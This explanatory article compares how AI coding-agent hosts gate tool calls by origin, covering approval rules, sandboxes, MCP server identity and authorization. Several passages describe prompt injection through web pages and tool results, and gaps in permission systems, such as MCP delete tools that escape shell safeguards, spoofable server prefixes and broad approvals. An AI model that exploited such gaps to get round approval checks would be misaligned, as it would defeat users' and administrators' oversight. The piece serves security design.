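# Trust by tool origin in AI agent permission systems

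## What does a permission system decide, and whose tools does it govern?

A language model alone only writes text. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which let it read files, run commands, query databases or send messages. The host is the program that runs the model, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's code editor VS Code are hosts. Each contains a permission system that decides which tool calls go ahead, following rules called the permission policy.

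Built-in tools, such as a file editor or a shell (the program that executes typed commands), ship with the host. Third-party tools come from anyone other than the host's maker, and users add them by installing extensions, which are packages of outside tools or code. Permission policies often have different rules for the two groups about what may run without asking the user. They are strictest about mutating tools, which change something, such as a file, a database record, or a message in someone's inbox.

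### One tool call from start to finish

VS Code's *Understand tools in AI agents* gives the example of a user who wants a failing test fixed. The agent searches for the test, reads the code, edits a file, runs the test in the terminal and uses the output to decide whether to continue. Each action is a separate tool call and goes through the same cycle.

The host first sends the model the conversation so far and the name, description and schema (a formal list of accepted inputs) of every available tool. The model replies with a structured request that names the terminal tool and supplies the test command as its input. Nothing has happened on the user's machine yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), an account based on building one host and trying ten others, describes the model's reply as "a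 request, not a decision".

The host then checks the request against the permission policy to decide whether to allow it. If the policy allows the call, the host runs the command or, if the tool belongs to an outside program, forwards the request to that program and waits. The host includes the output in its next request to the model, which then either requests another tool or writes its final answer. The model works from the tool's schema and results and never receives its code.

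A refused call must still return a result so that the model has something to continue from. Joshi recommends that the refusal identify its source (a person, a rule, or the absence of anyone to ask) and state that the action did not happen, because a bare "denied" encourages the model to retry or look for a workaround. Joshi leaves open whether models then try the same action in another form.

Tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search and code execution, don't follow this cycle. The application usually receives the request and the result together, after the tool has run, so its main decision comes earlier, when it chooses whether to enable the tool.

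### Run, ask or refuse

A permission policy determines whether the host runs a tool call, asks the user about it, or refuses it. Claude Code expresses these outcomes as allow, ask and deny rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If a user denies every command of Amazon's cloud tool but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses the listing command, because an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. A deny rule that names a whole tool also hides the tool from the model, so the model cannot request it.

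The host asks through an approval prompt, which shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for a yes or a no. Some systems can have an AI answer instead. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex can pass eligible requests to a second AI agent for review, and Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier takes the user's place. Some sessions, such as a scheduled overnight job, have nobody to ask. For these, Joshi advises immediately refusing anything that would have led to a prompt, because the prompt would never be answered.

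The host enforces these rules regardless of what the model decides. A project's instruction file may tell the agent never to publish code, and the model may well comply, but only a deny rule makes the host block the attempt. This difference matters because text can mislead a model. VS Code also separates enabling a tool from approving a particular call. Enabling a tool lets the agent choose it, but does not approve everything the agent might do with it.

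### Approval and sandboxing

A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and network addresses a process can reach. Hosts often offer it alongside approval prompts, which serve a different purpose. According to VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, approval determines whether an action can run without confirmation, while sandboxing determines which resources a process can reach once it is running.

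Approval rules and sandboxes each cover a weakness in the other. An approval rule for shell commands checks the text of a command, but different commands can have the same effect. Anthropic warns that a rule against one form of a command does not stop the same program invoked in another form, and that a rule against reading a file does not stop a script that opens the file. A sandbox blocks the access however the command is written, but it does not check whether an action it allows is a good idea. If the project folder is inside the sandbox's boundary, an agent can delete everything in it. If the sandbox allows network access, the agent can push code, trigger a deployment or make a payment, and restoring the user's files does not undo any of these.

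The two controls also affect how often the host interrupts the user. By default, Codex gives shell commands no network access and lets them write only within the current workspace. The agent can read, edit and run routine commands freely within those limits, and Codex asks the user when the agent needs to go beyond them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents this as a remedy for approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many prompts to stop reading them. Similarly, when sandboxing is on in Claude Code, the default settings let most sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, even if the user has a general rule to ask about shell commands. Handing approvals to an automatic reviewer does not change the sandbox.

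"Sandboxed" means different things in different products. VS Code's sandbox allows outbound network access until the user restricts it, whereas Codex blocks it by default. Sandboxes usually enclose shell commands, and whether they also enclose extensions depends on the host and its settings.

### Where tools come from

Most third-party tools reach a host through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting hosts to separate programs, called MCP servers, that run the tools. An MCP server may run on the user's own laptop or on a company's computers, where the host reaches it over the internet. A connector is a link to an outside service. The host's maker lists or manages connectors, which are usually built on MCP. Editor extensions can also provide tools without MCP.

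| Source of the tool | Who supplies it | Where it runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the host | The host's maker | In the host, or in a process the host starts | VS Code's terminal tool |
| Local MCP server | Any developer or company | On the user's machine | A server that lets the agent query a local database |
| Remote MCP server or connector | Usually the operator of an outside service | On the operator's computers | The Microsoft Learn Docs connector, which retrieves official documentation |
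| Editor extension | The extension's publisher | Inside the editor | A test-running extension that offers its latest results as a tool |

How a tool connects to an agent doesn't reliably show who supplies it. GitHub manages the connector in the table, which reaches VS Code over MCP, but Microsoft owns GitHub, the editor and the documentation. Cowork, a mode in Anthropic's desktop app, likewise delivers Anthropic's own shell tool over MCP. In Claude Code, a rule denying the whole built-in shell also blocks the Cowork version, but a rule allowing the built-in shell doesn't extend to it.

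The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the permission decision to the host. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it prescribes no particular interface. The standard's general principles are stricter and require hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. A host that runs some MCP calls without a prompt is in effect relying on consent the user gave earlier, for example by saving an allow rule.

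Extensions can add more than tools. A skill is a text file of knowledge or instructions that the model loads when relevant. A hook is an action, often a script, that the host runs at a set moment, such as just before a tool call, without a request from the model. Hooks can also take part in the permission decision. Anthropic uses the word "plugin" for a single installable package of skills, hooks and MCP servers. Installing one plugin may therefore add new tools, new instructions, and code that runs without the model requesting it.

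### Reading and changing

Permission systems are usually more lenient with tools that only read, because a mistaken read does little harm while a mistaken change may be permanent. Claude Code treats a fixed list of shell commands as read-only, including those that list a folder or search a file, and normally runs them without a prompt. Codex has a setting under which only known-safe reads run automatically. Joshi found that several hosts also use this distinction to save time. They start reads while the model is still writing its reply but hold back anything that writes, because a read does no damage if the reply is abandoned.

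Even for familiar commands, it takes work to tell which uses only read data. The search command `find` reads folders, but with certain options it deletes what it finds. Listing a folder is a read unless the user sends the output to a file. The version-control program git may run scripts stored in an unfamiliar folder even when the user only asks for its status. Anthropic has the host prompt the user in such cases, and also whenever it cannot fully parse the command. This depends on detailed knowledge of each command, built up case by case.

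A call that changes nothing can still do harm through the information it sends out or brings back. The request itself may carry data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) addresses this risk for web addresses. If hostile text induces the model to fetch an address containing private information, the site's owner can read that information in the server's logs. The user may see nothing, since the fetch could be an image loading in the background. A list of reputable sites gives only partial protection, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's system therefore automatically fetches only the exact addresses that an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded. For any other address, it warns the user or tries a different source.

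On Windows, merely looking up a file on a network share can send the user's credentials to the computer that holds it, so Claude Code checks such reads separately. The operator of a remote MCP server receives every input by design, including the text of a search, so the Model Context Protocol advises hosts to show users the inputs before making the call.

Incoming content can carry a prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Early examples were direct commands placed on web pages. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and filters that screen incoming text usually miss the well-developed ones. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that succeeded against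 ChatGPT in half of the test runs. OpenAI therefore analyses the problem as a combination of a source, through which an attacker influences the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, a web page might be the source and an email tool the sink. Permission systems act mainly on the sink, by limiting what a deceived agent can do. A single third-party tool can be both source and sink, because it receives data from the conversation and returns results to it.

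### What the host's maker can know about a tool

The maker of a host wrote the built-in tools, or at least chose them, and can work through their behaviour option by option, as Anthropic did with `find` and git. An outside tool has had no such inspection. The Model Context Protocol's example of a tool definition, for a weather service, contains a name (`get_weather`), a display title, a one-sentence description and a single input, the location. The definition doesn't show whether the server records the locations, returns text meant to mislead the model, or alters a file. The standard's principles describe tools as "arbitrary code execution", meaning that the code behind the definition could do anything its environment permits. A definition may include a schema for the output, which lets the host check that the result has the right shape, but a server could do any of these things and still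 return a well-formed result.

The supplier may add tool annotations, which are labels that describe the tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. The standard requires hosts to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is sensible but circular, because a host can rely on a label about what the tool does only if it already trusts whoever supplied it. The host's maker therefore has only the tool's name, its description and the supplier's claims to judge the tool by.

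A policy that sorts tools by origin assumes that the supplier's identity predicts what a tool will do. This is attractive because a host can attach a rule to origin before the first call, even without knowing what the tool will do. But origin describes only the supplier, and the harm comes from the call. The shell is a built-in tool in most coding agents and can erase a project with one command, while a third-party weather tool may only look up the weather.

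## How does a host know where a tool comes from?

A built-in tool is a function in the host's own code. When the model requests the file editor, the host calls that function directly. An MCP tool comes from a separate program. The host requests a list of the program's tools, and the program returns a definition of each.

A host can always tell whether a tool is part of its own code or arrived over MCP, but establishing who is responsible for an MCP tool is much harder.

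### Hosts, clients and servers

The host handles each connection through a component called a client. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) has the host create a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with that server. The host keeps the full conversation, sends each server only what it needs, and prevents servers from seeing into one another. Under this arrangement, one server cannot add a tool to another server's list, and the host can rely on one fact about each tool's origin, namely which connection delivered its definition.

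The transport, the channel that carries the messages, determines what is at the other end of a connection. The standard defines two transports. The first is stdio, named after standard input and output, the text channels of any command-line program. According to the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server as a process on the same machine, writes requests to its input and reads replies from its output. The host identifies the server by the command that started it, so the server is whatever is in the file the command points to or, if the command downloads a package by name, whatever the package source delivers under that name.

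The second transport is Streamable HTTP, which uses ordinary web requests. In the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server is an independent process that can handle many clients, and every message goes to a single web address, which the host uses to identify the server. If the address begins with "https", the web's certificate system confirms that the host has reached the right domain, but not what software runs there. An HTTP server can also run on the user's own machine, so a server that uses this transport is not necessarily remote.

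Tool definitions look the same over both transports because messages have the same meaning on each, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports. A definition has no field for a verified supplier. It may include icons, but the server chooses them, so a tool from an unknown developer could appear beside a famous company's logo.

### What the July 2026 specification authenticates

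The specification of 28 July 2026 changed how a server gives its name. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the new version drops the handshake that used to open each connection, and servers should instead include their name and version in every result. Hosts will encounter both methods for some time, because clients built with the official TypeScript toolkit perform the old handshake unless the developer opts out, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

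Moving the name did not make it more reliable. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* of the base protocol describes the name as self-reported and unverified. Hosts may display or log it but should not base security decisions on it.

The specification includes an authorization framework built on OAuth, the web standard that lets a user give one application access to an account held with another. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the framework optional and applies it only to HTTP. A client first contacts the server without credentials. The server refuses the request and identifies the authorization server it works with, a service that issues access tokens. The user logs in there and approves the access, and the client attaches the resulting token to every later request.

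A token proves that the client has permission to use the server, which must check that the token was meant for it. HTTP servers must also check which website a request came from, if the request includes that information, so that a malicious site cannot reach a server on a visitor's machine. Both checks protect the server from its callers, but they don't help a user find out whose server it is.

Other rules do protect the user's credentials. The client must state the server's exact address when it requests a token. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this ties the token to that server if the authorization server supports the feature. Since July, whenever the authorization server's reply includes its identity, the client must also compare that identity with the one it recorded earlier. The client must not reuse credentials issued by one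 authorization server with another.

Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that these rules make trust relationships more explicit and easier to verify. They do so for the relationships between clients, servers and authorization servers, but none of them links a server to the people who wrote it. The MCP server indicates which authorization server to use, so someone who set up both on a newly registered domain could follow every rule and still be a stranger to the user.

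The protocol establishes even less about local servers. A stdio server takes credentials from its environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a process at startup, instead of using the framework. A local database server may thus have the database password as soon as it starts, and no step in the protocol checks where the server's code came from.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency published two months before the July revision, found that many implementations omit authentication entirely. The revision tightened the rules for implementations that use the framework but left the framework optional. Under the standard, hosts are to believe tool annotations only from "trusted servers". Each host therefore has to decide from other evidence which servers those are.

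### Four parties behind one server

That evidence is easy to misread, because "where a tool comes from" can refer to four different parties. Suppose an independent developer writes an MCP server for querying databases. A software company packages the code and offers it for download. A bank's platform team installs the package and runs it on the bank's machines. A programmer at the bank then adds the server's address to the settings file of a shared project, and a colleague opens that project in VS Code.

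| Sense of origin | In this example | What that party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code | The independent developer | What the program was built to do |
| Who distributed it | The software company | Which copy of the code people install |
| Who configured it | The programmer | Which server the host contacts, and under what name |
| Who operates it | The bank's platform team | What is actually running, and who can read the inputs |

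Each party can cause a different problem. A careless author may leave a flaw in the code, and a dishonest distributor may alter a sound program. The programmer might enter the wrong address. The operator could record every query, even if the author's published code records nothing. With a local server, the user is usually the operator.

Evidence about one party is often no evidence about the others. The colleague may have good reason to trust the programmer but may never have heard of the developer.

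### Names and prefixes

A host usually identifies a server by the name in the settings entry that declares it. Whoever writes the entry picks that name.

A host needs to know which server a tool comes from because tool names can clash. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tool names should be unique within a server but can repeat across servers. For example, GitHub and the project tracker Jira both offer a tool called `create_issue`, according to Stacklok's *Tool aggregation and conflict resolution*, the documentation for a product that combines several MCP servers. The standard suggests that hosts put a server identifier in front of each tool name, but advises against using the name the server reports for itself, because two servers may report the same one. Claude Code follows this approach. *The Research*, a web page about name clashes, gives the example `mcp__localbrain__capture_thought`,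 in which `localbrain` is the server.

The prefix reliably shows which configured connection a tool belongs to, so a permission rule can use it to distinguish two `create_issue` tools. It doesn't show who supplied the tool. A settings file can name any program `github`, and the program's tools will then carry a `github` prefix. A person who sees that prefix in an approval prompt may well take it as proof that GitHub supplied the tool.

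Some systems also search for tools by name before connecting to a server. The NSA describes cases in which such systems searched public registries or local code and loaded code that attackers had given a matching name. Prefixes don't solve this, because the host adds them only after it has found a server. The NSA points to a lack of unique tool identifiers and of strict rules about where a name may resolve.

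A gateway is a server that collects tools from several other servers and presents them as one list. By default, Stacklok's gateway adds a prefix to each tool's name to show which server it came from. But the host connects only to the gateway, so it cannot check for itself where a tool came from. A rule that trusts the gateway therefore covers every server behind it.

### Settings files

The file that declares a server is good evidence of who configured it. An entry in the user's personal settings normally means the user added it, or ran an installer that did.

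Installation links make this less certain, since one click can add a local server that the user knows nothing about. For such links, the Model Context Protocol requires the host to show a clear warning and the exact command, untruncated and with all its arguments, before running anything. VS Code and Cursor, another code editor with an AI agent, ask for consent at this point. A user who reads the command can learn which program will start, but little about what it does.

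An entry in a project's settings file shows only that someone with write access to the project put it there. In a company's private project, that person is probably a colleague, but in a project downloaded from the internet, it could be anyone whose contribution the maintainers accepted.

Administrators can also choose servers for a whole organisation. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), which is based on the release candidate rather than the final text, describes an extension to the standard that lets IT administrators manage access to servers centrally. Employees connect to the required servers automatically when they log in and don't have to authorise each one. The organisation has clearly approved these servers, but its own procedures determine whether anyone there examines their code, and employees cannot tell from the connection whether anyone did.

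### Publishers, registries and connector lists

A host usually tells where an editor extension comes from by its publisher, the name under which someone released the package. The publisher is the distributor and often, but not always, the author. For instance, a plugin can include an MCP server that the plugin's publisher didn't write.

A registry is a catalogue where users or hosts can look up servers. How much a listing proves depends on what the registry checks. If the registry confirms that the publisher controls a particular account or web domain, the listing ties the server to that account or domain. If it checks nothing, the listing shows only that somebody submitted an entry. Neither kind of listing shows that anyone has reviewed the code.

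An organisation can learn more from a registry of its own. The NSA recommends that organisations with a code audit process apply their strictest review to MCP servers, run the servers locally where possible, and use a registry to make them available internally. A listing in that registry then records the employer's own decision about the server. The date of that decision also matters, because many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, according to the NSA.

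The host maker's own list of connectors is usually the strongest of these signals, because a company the user already relies on has chosen the service and manages the connection. A user is much less likely to reach an impostor through such a list than through an address copied from a web page. But the list doesn't establish who wrote the server, and the company may have no control over what the service returns. According to VS Code's guidance, content retrieved from a service is not automatically a trustworthy instruction, even if the user authorised the service.

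### VS Code's trust boundaries

VS Code turns several of these signals into decisions for the user. Its documentation calls them trust boundaries, and there are four.

The first concerns the workspace, the project folder open in the editor. Until the user trusts it, VS Code runs in a restricted mode that turns off features that a project could use to run code, such as automated tasks and debugging. It also disables agents.

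A second boundary applies to extension publishers. VS Code asks the user to trust a publisher before activating that publisher's extensions. This decision covers the publisher as a whole, so the user does not have to judge each tool in an extension.

In VS Code, whether an MCP server may start and provide tools depends partly on where the server is declared. A server declared in the workspace, in either `.vscode/mcp.json` or a `.mcp.json` file in the top folder, inherits the trust that the user gave to the workspace. A server declared elsewhere can require a separate decision, and VS Code can prompt the user again if the server's configuration changes.

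The last boundary covers network destinations. Approving a web address lets a tool send requests to that site. This approval is separate from any network limits in the sandbox.

Workspace servers can arguably inherit the workspace's trust, because a trusted workspace can already run code through its tasks and settings. Anyone able to add a malicious local server to the project could have added a malicious task instead, so a second prompt would add an interruption but little protection.

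The argument is weaker for remote servers. A user may trust a folder because its code is safe to build and run, without meaning to send parts of a conversation to an outside company whose address appears in one of the files. Users also have a strong incentive to trust the workspace, because they can't use agents in restricted mode. Trusting it admits the servers the project declares. Users can switch off particular tools afterwards, but only if they know the tools are there.

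When the colleague in the bank example trusts the shared project, VS Code also accepts the database server. That decision depends on trusting the programmer who edited the settings file and everyone else who can change the project. VS Code could have prompted the colleague about the server specifically if the colleague had added the same address to personal settings, and the prompt would have been about the publisher if the developer had released the same code as an editor extension.

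## Which tools run without asking, and does origin decide it?

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for developers who want to run agents on its servers. Unless the developer changes the settings, a tool's origin alone decides whether it needs confirmation. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the built-in toolset, which includes a shell, defaults to `always_allow`, so its calls run without confirmation, even a shell command that deletes a folder. Toolsets from MCP servers default to `always_ask`, so a call to one of their tools, even a weather lookup, pauses the session until the developer's application approves or refuses it.

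Anthropic's stated reason for the MCP default is that it keeps tools that a server adds later from running without approval. A server's operator can add tools after a developer has connected the server. The built-in toolset seems less likely to change, since its identifier, `agent_toolset_20260401`, contains a date and appears to name a fixed version. Anthropic's reason is a stronger argument for requiring approval for new tools than for tools the developer has already examined.

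Developers can override both defaults. They can set `always_allow` for all of a server's tools, as Anthropic's example does with a GitHub server, or for a single tool by name. With the server-wide setting, any tool the operator adds later will also run without asking, which the default exists to prevent. Approving tools by name keeps that protection. Developers can also require confirmation for built-in tools, for example only for the shell. Changes apply only to sessions created afterwards.

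Custom tools are exempt from these policies, regardless of how much harm they could do, because the developer's own application runs them. The application receives the model's request and decides whether to act on it before returning a result. If a custom tool issued refunds to customers, for example, the developer would have to build any approval step for it.

Managed Agents also has a policy called `auto`, under which the service judges each call by its input and context. In Anthropic's example, the service refuses a shell command that would delete a folder of reports, and the developer's application cannot overrule the refusal. Under the built-in toolset's default, the same command would run. Developers can apply `auto` to both built-in and MCP toolsets, but neither uses it by default.

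### Defaults on the user's own machine

Hosts that run on the user's machine make finer distinctions, at least among their own tools. In Claude Code's Manual mode, file edits and most shell commands need approval but file reads and searches don't, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists whether each built-in tool needs permission. For example, publishing a web page does, but cancelling a scheduled task doesn't, probably because the tasks belong to the current session. Calls to MCP tools need the user's approval unless a rule allows them.

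According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Enterprise plans, sessions that use an API key and non-interactive runs still start in Manual mode. In auto mode, reads and edits in the working folder skip the classifier, while most shell commands and ordinary MCP calls go through it. A person can therefore review calls to an MCP server at one company while a classifier reviews calls to the same server at another.

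OpenAI calls Codex's usual sandbox and approval settings the Auto preset. Codex recommends this preset for folders under version control, where a program such as git saves earlier versions. For other folders it recommends a read-only setting, and it may start in that setting until the user trusts the folder. Codex can ask for approval before using connector tools marked as having side effects, and it always asks before using a connector or MCP tool marked as destructive. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a stricter option, added by OpenAI in July 2026, that makes Codex ask before using every connector or MCP tool not marked as read-only.

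Unless an organisation sets another default, VS Code starts Copilot sessions, which use GitHub's coding agent, at a level called Manual permissions. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that at this level, common read-only shell commands run automatically, but risky ones, such as the deletion commands `rm` and `del`, need approval. Other actions follow the approvals the user has saved.

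Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, starts in a mode that approves file edits automatically but asks before running shell commands and other sensitive tools. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, it also asks before any tool reaches outside the working folder or touches `.env` files, which often hold passwords. Mistral advises users to require approval for anything that touches an external system, even in this mode.

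Zed, another code editor with an AI agent, has a single default for built-in and third-party tools. According to Zed's *Tool Permissions*, that default is `confirm`. In version 0.224.0, this setting replaced an on-off switch for approving all tool actions.

The table compares these starting points. Its last column leaves out tool annotations except for Codex, whose default depends on them.

| Host and mode | Built-in reads | Built-in edits | Shell commands | Third-party tools |
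|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Run | Run | Run | Ask |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Run in the working folder | Ask | Ask, apart from a read-only list | Ask |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Run | Run in the working folder | Mostly go to the classifier | Go to the classifier |
| Codex, Auto preset | Run | Run in the workspace | Run in the sandbox, ask to go beyond it | Ask if marked destructive, may ask about other side effects |
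| VS Code, Manual permissions | Follow the user's approvals | Follow the user's approvals | Common reads run, risky commands ask | Ask unless approved |
| Mistral Vibe, default mode | Run in the working folder | Run in the working folder | Ask, apart from a read-only list | Set per tool; Mistral advises asking |
| Zed | Not among the tools with permission rules | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Only Managed Agents sorts tools purely by origin, and Zed's default ignores origin. In the other hosts, origin mostly determines how closely the host checks a call. For a built-in tool, the host checks whether the action reads or writes and which folder it touches. For an outside tool, it usually applies one rule to everything the tool can do.

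The lenient entries for built-in tools also have less to do with trust in their author than the table suggests. OpenAI wrote Codex's shell tool, but the model writes each command, and Codex lets commands run because the sandbox limits the damage. Edits are easy to allow because the user can review and undo them afterwards, which is how Anthropic recommends using the Claude Code mode that accepts edits automatically. Neither reason necessarily applies to an outside tool, which may run outside the sandbox and make changes that leave no trace in the project folder.

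### Approving a source as a whole

To limit approval fatigue, most hosts let users approve tools in bulk, usually by source. VS Code's approval screen groups tools by MCP server or extension, and users can trust a whole group with one checkbox or expand it and choose tools individually. The screen has separate permissions for running a tool without confirmation and for adding its result to the conversation without review. A user can therefore let a web-search extension run without confirmation and still check its results for prompt injection.

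Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has a coarser control, a `trust` setting for each MCP server. Google's *MCP servers with Gemini CLI* says the setting is off by default and that turning it on removes every confirmation for that server's tools. The user can limit what the trust covers by listing the tools the server may offer. These settings have no effect in a folder the user hasn't trusted, because Gemini CLI does not connect to MCP servers there, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*.

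OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists `auto`, `prompt` and `approve` as Codex's three approval modes. Users can set one mode for a whole MCP server or connector and a different one for a particular tool.

In Claude Code, a user can deny every MCP tool from every server with a single rule, `mcp__*`. The same text has no effect as an allow rule, because Anthropic requires each allow rule for MCP tools to name a specific server.

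Claude Code also asks the user before it uses a server declared in a project's settings file, whereas VS Code trusts such a server if the user has trusted the workspace. Anthropic notes that non-interactive and cloud sessions cannot show this prompt, so they load the project's servers without asking. The permission policy still applies to each call, but nobody has approved the servers themselves.

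### Rules about what a call contains

Bulk approval matters more for outside tools because users often can't set narrower rules for them. A user can tell Claude Code to allow `git log` but not other git commands, to permit edits only in a documentation folder, or to fetch pages only from one website. These rules restrict the arguments the model supplies in a call. An allow rule for an MCP tool can specify the server or the tool, but not the arguments.

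Other hosts also allow finer-grained approval for built-in tools than for MCP tools. GitHub's examples show that rules in Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, can name a particular shell command, while rules for MCP name a server or one of its tools. In Zed, a prompt for a built-in tool can offer to approve a pattern, such as commands that begin the same way, but a prompt for an MCP tool can only offer to approve the whole tool.

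| Host | What a rule for a built-in tool can specify | What a rule for an outside tool can specify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Command pattern, file path or web domain | Server or tool, plus one input in some deny rules |
| Codex | Writable folders, network destinations and command rules | Server, connector or tool |
| VS Code | Command, website, file or folder | Server, extension or tool |
| Copilot CLI | Shell command | Server or tool |
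| Zed | Pattern in a command, path, web address or search query | Tool |
| Mistral Vibe | Command prefix or path | Tool |

Gemini CLI's policy engine can likewise allow a shell command based on its opening words. Google's *Policy engine* includes an example that approves `git status` this way, whereas the `trust` setting applies to a server and all its tools.

The host could check the arguments of outside tools too, since it receives them before it forwards the call. Claude Code does this only with deny rules that the user passes when starting the program, which can match one input of an MCP tool. It ignores such rules in settings files. Anthropic doesn't offer this for allow rules, on the grounds that one acceptable value wouldn't show that the whole call is safe.

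That objection is stronger for outside tools than for built-in ones. Anthropic wrote the file editor, so it knows that the `file_path` input names the file that will change. Claude Code also follows links in the file system, and an allow rule applies only if both the requested path and the file it links to match. In an MCP tool, an input called `path` might name the file to delete, a folder to search or a template to copy. The schema specifies that the value is text, but not what the server will do with it.

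For example, suppose an MCP server offers one tool, `query`, which accepts any database command. If the user approves the tool so that the agent can look up last month's sales, that approval also covers a command that erases the sales table, because both commands reach the host under the same tool name. Anthropic recommends connecting such a server with a read-only database account, so that the database rejects the change even if the host allows it. For a remote server, the user can narrow the scopes, which are the categories of access that the login grants. Anthropic's example for Slack lets the agent read channels, search and post. Removing the posting scope should leave it able only to read and search.

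Users willing to write code can inspect calls in other ways. In Claude Code, a hook can check and refuse nearly every tool call, including calls to MCP tools. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, which covers a toolkit for building custom agents, describes a function in the developer's application that decides whether to allow calls no rule has settled. These options give outside tools some of the precision that built-in tools have from the start, but someone has to work out each tool's inputs and update the checks when the tool changes.

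Finer rules don't necessarily make the built-in tool safer, because they match only a command's text. In Anthropic's example, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub fails to match a request that puts an option before the address or uses a short link that redirects to GitHub. Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A rule that covers a whole tool can also be quite precise if the tool is narrow. Approving `create_issue` on a GitHub server lets the agent open issues and nothing else, provided the server does what it claims. The lack of argument rules matters most with outside tools that accept a path, a command or a database query, because one approval covers both harmless and destructive calls.

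### Deleting a file in three hosts

Suppose an agent tidying a project decides that `old-plan.md` is no longer needed. It could delete the file with `rm` in the built-in shell, with a delete tool from a local MCP server, or, if the file is in an online drive, through a remote connector. If the user has only one copy, the result is the same whichever tool the agent uses.

| Host and mode | Built-in shell | Local MCP server | Remote connector |
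|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Claude Code, accepting edits | Runs in the working folder | Asks | Asks |
| Codex, Auto preset | Runs in the workspace | Asks if the tool is marked destructive | Asks if the tool is marked destructive, unless the user has blocked such tools |
| VS Code, Manual permissions | Asks, but may run unasked in the sandbox | Asks unless the user approved the tool or server | Asks unless the user approved the tool or server |

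In Claude Code's Manual mode, all three routes lead to a prompt, so origin makes no difference until the user saves an approval. A saved rule for a shell command covers the command shown in the prompt, while one for the MCP server's delete tool covers every file the tool can reach.

Origin starts to matter when the user has chosen to accept edits automatically. Anthropic includes `rm` among the commands this mode approves inside the working folder, so it deletes the file without a prompt. A call to the local MCP server to delete the same file still needs approval because it isn't on the mode's list, even though it has the same effect and differs only in its source.

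A company's administrator can require approval for every call to a connector's delete tool. Claude Code then prompts the user even in the mode that otherwise skips permission checks, and an allow rule on the user's machine does not remove the prompt. According to Anthropic, however, the setting does not apply to Claude Code in local sessions of the desktop app, which follow the ordinary permission rules. An administrator who wants to rule out deletion there has to block the tool altogether.

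Codex restricts its shell much less than a third-party tool marked as destructive. In the Auto preset, `rm` can delete a workspace file without a prompt, and the sandbox doesn't block it. Codex makes the `.git` folder, where git stores earlier versions, read-only to sandboxed commands, so the user can recover committed files but not work that was never committed. A drive connected from outside may have no such history, which is a good reason to ask before deleting from it.

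Codex users can also block a connector's destructive tools outright. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this setting and how Codex remembers approvals. If the user chooses to remember an approval for a connector's tool, Codex records the server, connector and tool name for the rest of the session, but not the file. A remembered approval to delete `old-plan.md` can therefore let the agent delete another file with the same tool without asking again.

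VS Code asks before running `rm` by default. With the sandbox on, `rm` can run without a prompt, even if the user wrote a rule that requires approval for it, because Microsoft lets Copilot sessions approve sandboxed commands before the user's terminal rules apply. VS Code applies the same check to the local server and the connector, regardless of where the server runs. It looks for an approval of the tool or its source, and asks the user if it finds none.

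Origin also stops mattering when the user switches to the Allow all level, where every call runs without confirmation. VS Code always uses this level for agent sessions that work in a separate copy of the project, called a worktree. The worktree keeps a mistaken shell command from damaging the user's main files, but it doesn't protect an online drive, because tools reach the same drive from either copy.

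### Where the shell gets the stricter check

Some hosts check their own shell more strictly than a tool from an extension. In one of GitHub's examples for Copilot CLI, the user allows all tools without approval except `rm` and `git push`. An MCP tool that deletes files doesn't match either exception, so it would run. Zed's quick-start example similarly requires confirmation for most terminal commands but sets the global default to allow, which MCP tools follow.

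Built-in safeguards against catastrophic deletion also don't cover MCP tools. Zed always blocks terminal commands that would recursively delete the home folder, the current folder or the whole disk, but this protection doesn't apply to MCP tools or even to Zed's own built-in tool for deleting files. Claude Code has a comparable check for `rm` and `rmdir`. No allow rule can approve these commands on the home folder or the working folder, and even the mode that skips permission checks still asks the user. The check doesn't cover a delete tool from an MCP server because the host doesn't see it run either command.

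Claude Code's auto mode also treats broad shell rules more strictly than broad MCP rules. When a session enters the mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow every shell command or any script in a language such as Python, so that the classifier can review those calls. Anthropic's list of suspended rules does not include rules that allow every tool from an MCP server, so those rules still approve ordinary calls before they reach the classifier.

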